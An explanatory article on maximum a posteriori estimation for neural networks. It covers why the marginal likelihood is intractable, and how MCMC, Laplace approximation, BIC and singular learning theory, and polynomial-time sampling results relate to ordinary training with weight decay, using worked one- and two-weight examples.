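# Maximum a posteriori estimation in deep learning: why the normalising constant is intractable and what is lost by training without it

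## Bayes' rule for a network's weights, and training as finding its peak

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation picks the most probable value of an unknown quantity, given some data and a prior assumption about which values are plausible. In deep learning, the unknown quantity is a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers (often millions or billions) that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Most people who train networks describe their work as minimising a loss function, usually with a penalty on large weights, called weight decay. This procedure has the same mathematical form as MAP estimation, so it can be compared with a full Bayesian treatment to see what it leaves out.

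A full Bayesian treatment starts from a probability distribution over every possible setting of the weights. Ordinary training keeps a single setting and never computes the constant that would make this distribution add up to one. The known faults of trained networks, such as overconfidence, arise because training maximises over the settings, whereas Bayesian prediction averages over them. The missing constant is not the cause, since Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw samples from a distribution, also does without it and still represents the whole distribution.

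### The distribution over weights

Take a classifier that sorts images into classes. Write w for its weights and D for a training set of n images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. For any fixed w, the network assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each label y that the image x might have. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to all the training labels together, which is the product of the n separate probabilities if the examples are independent. The prior, p(w), is a distribution over weights that someone chooses before looking at the data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

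p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator is the normalising constant, which statisticians also call the evidence or the marginal likelihood:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

It is one number. As Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out, it does not depend on w, which is why textbooks often write only that the posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood. That product is the unnormalised posterior. Anyone with the network and the training set can evaluate it at a chosen w by running the data through the network once. The integral needs every w at once, which is out of reach for a network of useful size. (A classifier also has a small normaliser inside it, the softmax function, which makes the class probabilities for one image sum to one. That sum has one term per class and costs almost nothing.)

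To predict the label of a new image x, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

A Bayesian neural network predicts in this way, exactly or approximately. Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that helped found the field, identified two distinguishing features of the Bayesian approach: the choice of a prior, and prediction by integrating over the posterior. Later writers emphasised the integral nearly exclusively. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, argued that marginalisation (averaging over the weights) makes a method Bayesian, and that neither a prior nor Bayes' rule is enough. *Bayesian inference* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the field's name, which honours Bayes' theorem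 even though the law of total probability, the rule behind the averaging, is just as important.

The averaging matters because of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Many weight settings fit the training set about equally well but disagree about the new image. More data would reduce this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes themselves, as when a blurred image could be either of two digits, and it remains however much data one collects. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the distinction is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the chosen model and features. Calibration is a separate property that can be checked against outcomes. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given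 with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### From the posterior to the training loss

The MAP estimate is the weight setting at which the posterior density is highest. To find it, first take logarithms. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the peak stays where it was, and the products turn into sums:

log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D)

Training moves the weights along the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each weight. The last term is the same for every w, so its gradient is zero, and an optimiser would take the same steps with or without the exact value of p(D). Dropping the constant therefore introduces no approximation into training.

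The first term is the sum of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) over the training examples. With its sign flipped, it is the cross-entropy loss that nearly every classifier minimises. (For a regression network with Gaussian noise, the same term gives squared error up to a scale factor.)

The middle term depends on the prior. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s², independent for each weight, and then

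log p(w) = −|w|² / (2s²) + a constant,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, and the new constant belongs to the Gaussian and again has zero gradient. Now flip the sign of the whole expression, so that maximising becomes minimising, and divide by n, because deep learning software normally works with the average loss per example. What remains to be minimised is

(1/n) Σ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + |w|² / (2ns²)

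That is average cross-entropy plus a penalty on squared weights. Practitioners commonly write the penalty as (λ/2)|w|² and call λ the weight decay, so λ = 1/(ns²).

Suppose there are 50,000 training images and each weight has a prior variance of 1/5, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. Then ns² = 10,000 and λ = 0.0001, a familiar setting for image classifiers. Converting λ back to a prior variance depends on whether the software includes the half in the penalty. If it omits the half and penalises λ|w|², the same 0.0001 corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) mistakenly omits the half. For a prior of precision λ (one over the variance), it adds λ|w|² to the summed loss, which is twice the penalty that the derivation gives.

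The formula also includes n, which people tend to forget. A prior is supposed to be fixed before the data arrive, so λ should fall in inverse proportion to n as the training set grows. Someone who keeps λ at 0.0001 while moving from 50,000 images to 1.2 million reduces the implied prior variance from 1/5 to 1/120, probably without meaning to. Within limits, the exact variance may not matter greatly. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) varied it for networks that average over sampled weights, on image and film-review data, and found that a very small variance hurt performance while a wide range of larger ones worked well.

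With a flat prior, which gives every weight setting equal density, the penalty vanishes and MAP estimation becomes maximum likelihood. Wilson notes that a flat prior has no effect on where the optimiser ends up but can have a large effect on an average over weight settings, because it changes how much each region of weight space counts.

### Maximising and sampling use the same numbers

The oldest general MCMC recipe, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, shows how little the constant has to do with the matter. In its simplest form it starts from some weight setting w and repeats a short loop. It proposes a new setting w′ by a small random change. It computes the ratio

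r = p(D | w′) p(w′) / [p(D | w) p(w)]

and moves to w′ for certain if r is at least 1, or with probability r if it is less. Otherwise it stays put. Either way it records where it is. Strictly, r should be the ratio of the two posterior densities, but p(D) would appear once above the line and once below, and it cancels. *Scalable Bernoulli Factory MCMC for Intractable Marginalised Posteriors* (2025) makes the same observation in terms of posterior odds, which need no normalising constant. The recipe does fail if even the unnormalised posterior is too hard to evaluate at a point, but a network classifier does not have that problem.

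In training, a gradient optimiser tries to move to more probable weight settings. The Metropolis–Hastings chain also accepts some moves to less probable settings and rejects others, at rates that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The chain therefore does not collapse onto the MAP estimate, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) stresses. Once it has produced S weight settings w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ˢ⁾, the posterior predictive distribution is approximately their average prediction, (1/S) Σ p(y | x, w⁽ʲ⁾). In the conference paper *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) base their case for sampling in neural networks on the same unnormalised product of likelihood and prior.

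Researchers disagree about whether such a chain can explore the weights of a large network in reasonable time. If it fails, it does so because the space is vast and awkwardly shaped, and knowing p(D) would not help.

The constant itself can help in choosing the prior variance and the architecture, because it depends on both, though not on w. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992), MacKay used it to set the strength of weight decay and to rank networks with different numbers of hidden units. Practitioners usually make these choices by testing on held-out data.

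### A network with one weight

A network with one weight w and one input x shows the difference and is small enough to solve completely. It assigns probability σ(wx) to a positive label, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. The prior on w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The training set has three examples, all with x = 1 and a positive label.

The likelihood is σ(w)³. Multiplying it by the prior density and integrating numerically over w gives the normalising constant, about 0.190. This is the model's probability of three positives in a row before any data are observed.

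For the MAP estimate, the slope of the log posterior has to be zero:

3(1 − σ(w)) − w = 0

The solution is w ≈ 0.88. All three examples are positive, so the likelihood keeps rising as w grows, and without the prior there would be no finite solution.

Dividing the unnormalised posterior by the normalising constant, 0.190, leaves its peak at w = 0.88. The height at the peak changes from 0.0956 to the true density, 0.503, and the height at w = 0 changes from 0.0499 to 0.262. A Metropolis–Hastings chain at the peak would accept a proposed jump to zero with probability 0.52 under either pair of numbers.

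At x = 1, where all the data lie, the MAP weight gives a positive label a probability of σ(0.88) ≈ 0.71 and the posterior average gives 0.69, a negligible difference. At x = 10, far outside the data, the MAP weight gives σ(8.8) ≈ 0.9998, while the average gives about 0.87.

This happens because the posterior is wide, with a standard deviation of 0.80 against the prior's 1, since three examples carry little information. About 12% of its probability lies on negative weights. At x = 1, a slightly negative weight still predicts a probability near one half, so it hardly moves the average. At x = 10, nearly all the negative weights predict a negative label, most of them firmly, so they lower the average probability of a positive label by roughly their share of the posterior. The MAP estimate leaves them out because it uses a single weight, and multiplying that weight by ten gives near certainty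 from only three observations. MacKay's paper called the corresponding correction to the most probable classifier's outputs "moderation".

Band and colleagues use a standard split of uncertainty into two kinds. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. In the same example, the epistemic share is about 9% of the total at x = 1 and about 77% at x = 10. For a MAP network this share is zero everywhere, because a single weight setting gives only one prediction to average. Band and colleagues therefore describe MAP networks as unable to capture epistemic uncertainty, though their class probabilities can still express aleatoric uncertainty.

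Another, less well-known weakness of the MAP estimate is that it depends on how the model is parameterised. If we describe the same model by v = eʷ instead of w, each setting of the weight makes the same predictions and every event keeps its posterior probability. But the density is multiplied by dw/dv = 1/v, which moves its peak. The MAP estimate for v corresponds to w ≈ 0.29, which predicts 0.57 at x = 1 instead of 0.71. The prediction averaged over the posterior is 0.69 under both parameterisations.

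The example has very little data and a test point ten times farther out than any training point, so the gap at x = 10 does not predict the gap for real networks. Wilson concedes that there may be almost no difference between the two predictions if the posterior is sharply peaked, but argues that the posteriors of deep networks usually are not, because the networks have many more weights than the data can determine.

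### How real training departs from exact MAP

The derivation above assumes a fixed data set, a fixed penalty, and an optimiser that reaches the posterior's peak. Real training breaks each of these assumptions.

Many practitioners use early stopping, which means halting training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. This leaves the weights somewhere on the path between their random start and the peak. In the one-weight example, five steps of gradient ascent from zero with a step size of 0.1 reach only w ≈ 0.53, and the prediction at x = 10 is 0.995 instead of the 0.9998 given by the peak. Early stopping can therefore act like a stronger prior, but where training stops depends on the starting point, the step size and the held-out set, none of which appears in the posterior.

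Data augmentation complicates the likelihood because it makes n, the number of training examples, unclear. Image classifiers usually train on new randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of each picture on every pass. If every copy counts as a new example, the likelihood counts one photograph many times. If the loss averages over the copies, it is no longer the log probability of the labels that people collected. Researchers have found that artificially sharpened posteriors, known as cold posteriors, often predict better than the posterior itself, and Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of that effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood.

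The link between weight decay and the Gaussian prior is also weaker than the algebra suggests, because it depends on the optimiser. It holds for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples. The penalty (λ/2)|w|² has gradient λw, so each step with learning rate η multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ before applying the gradient of the loss. Shrinking the weights this way is therefore equivalent to penalising their squares. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), this equivalence holds only for unmodified SGD.

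Most large models are trained with variants of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients get less decay than others. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed applying the decay directly to the weights, separately from the scaled step. This version, AdamW, cut test error on image benchmarks by about 15% relative to Adam with the ordinary penalty. The paper also proved that no ordinary squared penalty reproduces AdamW.

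Loshchilov and Hutter show that if AdamW's scaling factors stayed fixed, it would minimise the loss plus a squared penalty that is heavier on weights with large gradients. This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a different variance for each weight, but the variances depend on the training data, and a prior should not. In practice, the factors change at every step. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that the point AdamW settles at need not be a stationary point of the training objective. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) shows that if AdamW converges, it reaches a candidate solution to a different problem, which is to minimise the loss with a cap on the size of the largest weight. The prior that matches this cap is flat inside a box and zero outside it, unlike a Gaussian.

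Nobody sets AdamW's decay as a prior, as is confirmed by the values in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for large language models. With a trillion training tokens, λ = 1/(ns²) would then imply an absurdly small prior standard deviation of about three millionths per weight. People choose the value because training goes well with it. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, studied both image networks and language models and concluded that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser but helps by changing the training dynamics. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found part of the mechanism, which is that decay slows the growth of the loss surface's curvature during training. Loshchilov and Hutter credit Laurence Aitchison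 with a Bayesian account of decoupled decay, but it treats the best weights as drifting from step to step, so it concerns a different posterior from the one defined here.

A network's posterior has many peaks. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, gives a different weight setting that computes the same function, so every peak has a huge number of exact copies. There are also peaks that compute different functions. An optimiser finds a local peak at best, with no way to check whether a higher one exists, and it may not reach even a local peak. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, tracked the weights of networks whose loss had levelled off and found them still moving long distances through flat regions.

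For many modern architectures, a proper peak may not exist. Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network, so multiplying certain weights by a positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. As those weights shrink towards zero along a straight line, the likelihood stays constant while the Gaussian prior keeps rising. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that the penalised loss has no stationary point unless those weights are all zero, where the normalisation breaks down. Software avoids the breakdown by adding a tiny constant inside the layer. This creates stationary points, but they are so sharp that gradient descent with a practical step size cannot settle into them. Training such a network therefore ends at a point where the loss is low but its gradient is not zero.

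## Why the normalising constant cannot be computed

Computing the normalising constant p(D), sampling from the posterior and computing the posterior predictive distribution are separate tasks that differ in difficulty. Writers often give p(D) as the reason Bayesian prediction is hard for neural networks. In *Bayesian Neural Networks*, for example, Goan and Fookes (2020) attribute the intractability of the posterior largely to the integral for p(D).

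### The constant, the samples and the average

Substituting Bayes' rule into the posterior predictive distribution turns it into a ratio of two integrals:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(D | w) p(w) dw / ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

The integral in the denominator is p(D). Even if its exact value were known, the integral in the numerator would still have to be computed, and it is over the same space and about as hard. Robert (2013) writes the posterior mean of a parameter as the same kind of ratio in *Bayesian Computational Tools*.

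The upper integral is the normalising constant for the training set with the new example (x, y) added. In the one-weight network described earlier, the constant is 0.190 for three positive labels at x = 1 and 0.132 for four. Their ratio, 0.69, is the averaged prediction at x = 1. A method that could compute the constant for any training set could therefore also make predictions, but it would need a new integral for every new input and label, because the constant for the original training set gives no predictions on its own.

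Averaging over posterior samples, as described earlier, avoids both integrals, but the samples are hard to get. If the predictions for an image have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the posterior, 100 independent samples estimate their average with a standard error of 0.03, however many weights the network has.

The constant is hard to estimate from posterior samples, though. They lie where the posterior is high and carry little information about how much of the prior lies elsewhere, which p(D) also depends on. In principle, they can still give an estimate, because the average of 1/p(D | w) over the posterior equals 1/p(D). But Robert warns that these harmonic mean estimates are "fraught with danger". The average depends heavily on rare samples with a tiny likelihood, and a run that misses them gives a constant that is far too large.

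### No formula and no grid

For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the integral is easy to compute. The log likelihood and the log prior are both quadratic in the weights, so their sum is too. The integral of the exponential of a quadratic has a standard formula in any number of dimensions, and most of the computation is one determinant. A large number of weights therefore does not by itself make the constant intractable.

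With a hidden layer, the exponent is no longer quadratic in the weights. If the network computes v·tanh(ux), the exponent contains v² multiplied by a nonlinear function of u. No general formula covers the resulting integral, and even the one-weight classifier needed numerical integration. Robert calls closed forms very rare except with conjugate priors, which are chosen so that the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior.

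The simplest form of numerical integration evaluates the unnormalised posterior at every point of a grid. With 100 points per weight, one weight takes 100 evaluations and ten weights take 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. Each evaluation is a pass through the whole training set, so at a billion passes per second, ten weights would take over 3,000 years. Even a grid with only two points per weight would need about 10¹⁵⁹ evaluations for a network with 528 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

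### Draws from the prior almost never fit the data

Random sampling avoids the grid. Since p(D) is the average likelihood under the prior, one can draw S weight settings from the prior, compute the likelihood of each and take the mean. This estimate equals p(D) on average for any S and any number of weights. Robert uses the method to estimate the ratio of two normalising constants for models with one unknown parameter and 19 observations, and the estimate stabilises within 100,000 draws.

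With more weights, the estimate stays right on average but becomes unreliable in any single run. Suppose a network has ten weights and fits the data only if each weight falls in a particular region that holds a tenth of its prior probability. Then, on average, one draw in 10¹⁰ fits. If the likelihood is ℓ for draws that fit and zero for all others, the true constant is ℓ × 10⁻¹⁰. With probability 0.9999, none of a million draws fits and the estimate is zero. If one draw fits, the estimate is ℓ × 10⁻⁶, which is 10,000 times too large. With S draws, the variance of the estimate relative to the square of the true value is about 10¹⁰/S, so a standard error of 1% takes 10¹⁴ draws.

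Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, generalised this result. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from weighted draws from another. They showed that it needs roughly exp(KL) draws, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under the target distribution of the log ratio between the target density and the density the draws come from. This holds when the log ratio does not vary too much around its average, as is common in large systems. To prove that fewer draws are not enough, they used the function that equals 1 everywhere. When the draws come from the prior and the target is the posterior, the estimate for this function is the estimated normalising constant divided by the true one. With far fewer than exp(KL) draws, the estimated constant will most likely be too low.

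The divergence adds up over weights. Suppose each weight's posterior is an independent Gaussian, ten times narrower than the prior and centred one prior standard deviation from zero. Each weight then contributes about 2.3 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which multiplies the required number of draws by about ten. Ten weights need about 10¹⁰ draws, and 528 weights need more than 10⁵²⁸.

The variance overstates the number of draws needed. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the draws are counts of heads in N tosses of a coin, and the target is the same count for a coin with a different bias. For 100 tosses of a fair coin and a target bias of 0.9, their formulas give about 10¹⁶ draws based on the divergence and 3 × 10²¹ based on the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) traces such gaps to rare, very large weights, which dominate the variance but have less effect on an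 average of logarithms. The variance can be infinite while the divergence is finite. By either measure, the number of draws grows exponentially with the number of tosses.

Less noisy data makes the normalising constant harder to compute. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) studies how the posterior differs more from the prior as the observations become less noisy, the prior becomes wider and the number of dimensions rises. Large networks with wide priors and clean labels meet all three conditions.

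*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) studies Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. It estimates that a random draw from the model's initialisation distribution has about a one in 10 to the power 360 million chance of behaving like the trained model, to within a divergence of 0.01 nats between their predictions. This estimate covers only one neighbourhood around one trained network. Other networks may fit the same text equally well, so the fraction of random draws that fit could be larger. The method also tends to underestimate volumes. But even if the estimate were too low by millions of orders of magnitude, sampling from the prior would still be hopeless.

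One can estimate the neighbourhood's volume by picking random directions from the trained weights, measuring how far the behaviour stays the same along each, and averaging the implied volumes. In the same work, Scherlis and Belrose report that this estimate is unbiased but, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small, because random directions almost always miss the few long ones that hold most of the volume. They improved it by favouring flatter directions, which they found using the gradient statistics that the Adam optimiser already stores.

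Drawing weights at random until a network fits the data can work on small problems. Scherlis and Belrose cite experiments by Chiang and colleagues with a procedure of this kind, called "Guess & Check". The networks it found generalised much like those trained by gradient descent, but the experiments covered only very simple tasks.

### Many peaks, and many copies of each

Drawing samples from regions where the likelihood is high would be an improvement, and training finds one such region. But the integral includes all of them, and if they are far apart, samples from one contain no information about the size of the others. Suppose two peaks have the same height and every path between them crosses points where the log posterior is at least 50 nats lower. The density at those points is at most e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², of its value at the peaks, so a Metropolis–Hastings chain that takes small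 steps will practically never cross from one peak to the other.

Part of this multiplicity is redundant because of the hidden-unit swaps described earlier, and some activation functions add further symmetries. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of all weights into a tanh unit (including its bias) and all weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of H tanh units has H! orderings and 2ᴴ sign patterns, and therefore H! × 2ᴴ equivalent weight settings. For H = 50 that is about 3 × 10⁷⁹. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ for 128 units. In a network with several hidden layers, the counts for each layer are multiplied together.

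The number of exact copies does not make the integral intractable. A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight gives all the copies the same density, and the likelihood is the same for all of them too. One can therefore divide the weight space into M = H! × 2ᴴ regions that mirror one another and have equal integrals. The normalising constant is M times the integral over one region, and M is known.

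M does not affect predictions, because it multiplies both integrals in the predictive ratio and cancels. Wiese and colleagues prove that one region without duplicates is enough to obtain the full predictive distribution, so a chain that stays near one copy does not need to visit the others.

Anyone who estimates the constant from a single peak has to multiply the estimate by M. For 50 tanh units, this adds 183 nats to the logarithm of the constant, which is more than enough to reverse a comparison between networks of different widths.

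The proof of Wiese and colleagues requires a finite number of copies, which excludes networks with the ReLU activation (zero for negative inputs and the identity for positive ones). Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged, so the equivalent settings form continuous curves. The density of a Gaussian prior varies along these curves because the rescaling changes the sum of squared weights.

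The main difficulty comes from peaks that correspond to different functions. Their relative sizes affect both the constant and the average prediction, and cannot be worked out from symmetry. Some peaks may be less separate than they appear. Wiese and colleagues cite research that connects trained networks through regions of nearly constant loss, in some cases after aligning their hidden units.

### The Laplace approximation

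The integral around a single peak would be easy if the peak were Gaussian. The Laplace approximation assumes that it is. Let ŵ be the MAP estimate, let d be the number of weights, and define the energy

E(w) = −log [p(D | w) p(w)]

At ŵ the slope of E is zero, so the leading terms of its Taylor expansion are

E(w) ≈ E(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ)

where A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of E at ŵ, which measures curvature. Taking the exponential of −E and applying the Gaussian formula gives

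p(D) ≈ p(D | ŵ) p(ŵ) (2π)^(d/2) / √det A

The constant is approximately the height of the peak times its width, and high curvature means a narrow peak. For the one-weight network, A is 1.62 and the estimate is 0.188, close to the exact value of 0.190.

The earliest Bayesian treatment of a neural network that Goan and Fookes found gave no way to obtain the constant. Denker and LeCun then proposed the Laplace approximation as a practical method, and MacKay's evidence framework used the same approach.

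When n is large and the data constrain every direction in weight space, each eigenvalue of A (the curvature along one of d perpendicular directions) grows in proportion to n. The determinant then grows as nᵈ. If L is the average loss per example at the peak, taking logarithms and dropping terms that do not grow with n leaves

−log p(D) ≈ nL + (d/2) log n

This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to compare models. It penalises a model by half of log n for each weight. The penalty would be about 2,430 nats for a network with 528 weights and 10,000 examples, and a network with millions of weights would appear to be a terrible choice.

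The derivation fails when the data leave some directions in weight space unconstrained. The likelihood has no curvature in those directions, so its Hessian is degenerate (it has zero eigenvalues) and the determinant does not grow as nᵈ. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that neural networks are normally like this. For feedforward ReLU networks, the expected loss has a degenerate Hessian at every weight setting that reproduces the true distribution. They call using BIC for such networks a serious mathematical error.

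The Laplace formula fails even for a network with two weights in series, f(x) = uvx. Suppose that u and v have standard Gaussian priors, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, all n inputs are +1 or −1, and the labels have no correlation with the inputs. The likelihood is then its value at uv = 0 multiplied by exp(−nu²v²/2). The posterior peaks at u = v = 0, where u²v² has no curvature in any direction, so the only curvature in A comes from the prior. The Laplace formula therefore estimates the normalising constant as exactly the likelihood at the peak, which would be correct only if the likelihood were the same for all weights.

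For n = 10,000, exact integration gives a factor of 0.043. The BIC penalty corresponds to a factor of 1/n, or 0.0001. So the Laplace estimate is about 23 times too high and the BIC value about 400 times too low, in a model with only two weights. Most of the posterior lies along two thin ridges, where u or v is close to zero. A round Gaussian at the origin includes large areas between the ridges that are inconsistent with the data, while BIC treats the ridges as a single small spot.

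### Watanabe's formula

Sumio Watanabe worked out the correct growth rate for such models in a body of mathematics called singular learning theory. As Murfet and colleagues present it, the replacement for BIC is

−log p(D) ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the average loss at a weight setting that reproduces the true distribution. The number λ, the real log canonical threshold or learning coefficient, takes the place of d/2.

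To define λ, let K(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's predictions from the true distribution, averaged over inputs, which is zero when the weights w are perfect. Let V(t) be the prior probability of the weights with K(w) < t. As t shrinks towards zero, V(t) shrinks too, normally in proportion to t^λ, so λ measures how quickly weights with K(w) < t become rare under the prior as t decreases.

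Apart from the factor e^(−nL) and random fluctuations in the data, the normalising constant p(D) is the integral of e^(−nK(w)) over the prior. This exponential is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n, and negligible where K(w) is much larger than 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n.

If K is quadratic in all d directions, the region K(w) < t is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √t. Its volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and BIC is right. If only d′ directions affect the predictions and K is quadratic in those, λ = d′/2. General networks have more complicated shapes, and 2λ need not be a whole number. Watanabe's own definition uses the function

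ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)ᶻ p(w) dw

and takes −λ to be its largest pole, meaning the first point at which the function becomes infinite as z moves down from zero.

In the network f(x) = uvx, K is u²v²/2, and ζ(z) contains the separate integrals of |u|²ᶻ and |v|²ᶻ over the prior. Both integrals become infinite at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2, which is smaller than d/2 = 1. Watanabe's formula gives a factor of n^(−1/2), or 0.01, while the true value is 0.043. Much of the remaining gap comes from a smaller term in log log n, which appears because the two integrals diverge at the same point.

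Murfet and colleagues argue that λ may be much smaller than d/2 in deep networks, which would explain how a network with millions of weights can have a high marginal likelihood. But the formula does not make the constant computable. It describes growth as n becomes large and omits bounded terms, which can still amount to many nats. The standard theory also assumes that some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. That distribution is unknown, and λ depends on it as well as on the architecture and prior. Scherlis and Belrose add that sampling-based estimates of λ take many passes through the data, and that an exponent for very small t does not determine the volume at the values of t that matter in practice.

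### What complexity theory proves

The failure of known methods does not prove that no good method exists, and the theorems that people cite as proof are about a different kind of model, the belief network. A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a graph of variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on its parents. Despite the name, it is not a Bayesian neural network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the same for approximate inference in 1993 (recounted in Ajroud, Omri and colleagues, 2012, *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks*). If a problem is NP-hard, an algorithm that solved every instance quickly would also give fast algorithms for many other problems, including scheduling and logical satisfiability, that most computer scientists believe have none.

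The proof of the exact result represents each variable of a logical formula by a fair coin and adds further variables that compute the formula from the coins. The formula then has a nonzero probability of being true if and only if some assignment satisfies it. Anyone who could always compute such probabilities quickly could therefore quickly decide whether any formula is satisfiable. The probability is a sum over all assignments, much as p(D) is an integral over all weights.

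These statements concern the worst case, and many belief networks are easy instances. Ajroud and colleagues describe an exact algorithm by Judea Pearl that runs in polynomial time whenever the graph has no loops. Kevin Murphy and colleagues tried the same message-passing rules on graphs with loops, where the rules are not guaranteed to work. The method converged on every network they tested except a medical one, and when it converged, the answers were usually good approximations.

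Training has the same gap between theory and practice. Several theorems show that fitting a network with one hidden layer to zero training loss is NP-hard, yet practitioners routinely get close to zero. Ordinary data sets do not seem to resemble the hard instances. No theorem shows that the posterior of a typical trained network is hard to integrate or sample, and worst-case hardness is weak evidence that it is.

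### Posteriors with a polynomial-time sampler

McDonald and Barron (2024) prove in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* that, for a class of networks with one hidden layer, the posterior can be sampled in polynomial time even though it has many peaks.

The argument relies on log-concave densities, such as the Gaussian, whose logarithm never curves upwards. These densities have no separate peaks, and known MCMC methods sample them in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with dimension. For a network, the curvature of the log posterior is the sum of a term that is never positive and a term that multiplies each training error by the second derivative of the activation function. The second term can have either sign, so it can break log-concavity. It vanishes in a linear model, where the second derivative is zero.

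McDonald and Barron add an auxiliary variable for every pair of a training example and a hidden unit. Each variable equals the unit's total input from that example plus Gaussian noise. Given the values of these variables, the log density of the weights gains a quadratic term that curves downwards. If the noise is small enough, this term outweighs any upward curvature and makes the density of the weights log-concave. But if the noise is too small, the density of the auxiliary variables reproduces the peaks of the posterior. When that density is log-concave too, a sampler can draw the auxiliary variables and then the weights. The weights then come from the original posterior, and the procedure never uses p(D).

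The conditions are restrictive. The weights out of the hidden layer are fixed, and only the inner weights have a posterior. The task is regression with squared error. The activation function needs two bounded derivatives, which admits tanh but not ReLU. The prior is uniform over inner weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 for each hidden unit, so it does not correspond to ordinary weight decay. Finally, with H hidden units, m inputs and n examples, the number of inner weights must satisfy

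Hm ≥ C(βn)²

where β is a power applied to the likelihood (β = 1 for the ordinary posterior with unit noise), and C depends on the labels, the activation function and the size of the outer weights.

A second condition requires H to be less than βn divided by a logarithmic factor, so widening the hidden layer cannot provide enough weights. For 1,000 examples, β = 1 and outer weights whose absolute values sum to 1, the constants in the theorem imply more than 150 million inner weights but at most 44 hidden units, so each example would need over three million input features. McDonald and Barron expect their bound to be loose and conjecture that a number of weights proportional to βn, without the square, would suffice.

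They also could not show that the posteriors they can sample predict well. Their guarantees on prediction error apply to a discrete version of the prior, with settings that the sampling proof does not cover. In an earlier paper, *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (2024), they built a network one hidden unit at a time, fitting each new unit to the errors the previous ones left. In that version, a Gaussian prior works in any number of dimensions if its variance is small enough. The sampler then draws from a series of one-unit posteriors, not the joint posterior over all the weights.

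The result therefore has little direct use for present networks, but it shows that a posterior with many peaks can still be sampled.

### Direct estimates on small networks

The most successful methods for estimating the constant move from the prior to the posterior in many small steps, because a single large step is impractical. A common path raises the likelihood to a power β and increases β from 0 to 1, so that the distribution changes gradually from the prior to the posterior. At each step, an average over samples from the current distribution estimates the ratio of the next distribution's constant to the current one. Multiplying all the ratios gives p(D). If p(D) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, it can be split into a hundred ratios of about one tenth, each of which takes only a moderate number of samples to estimate.

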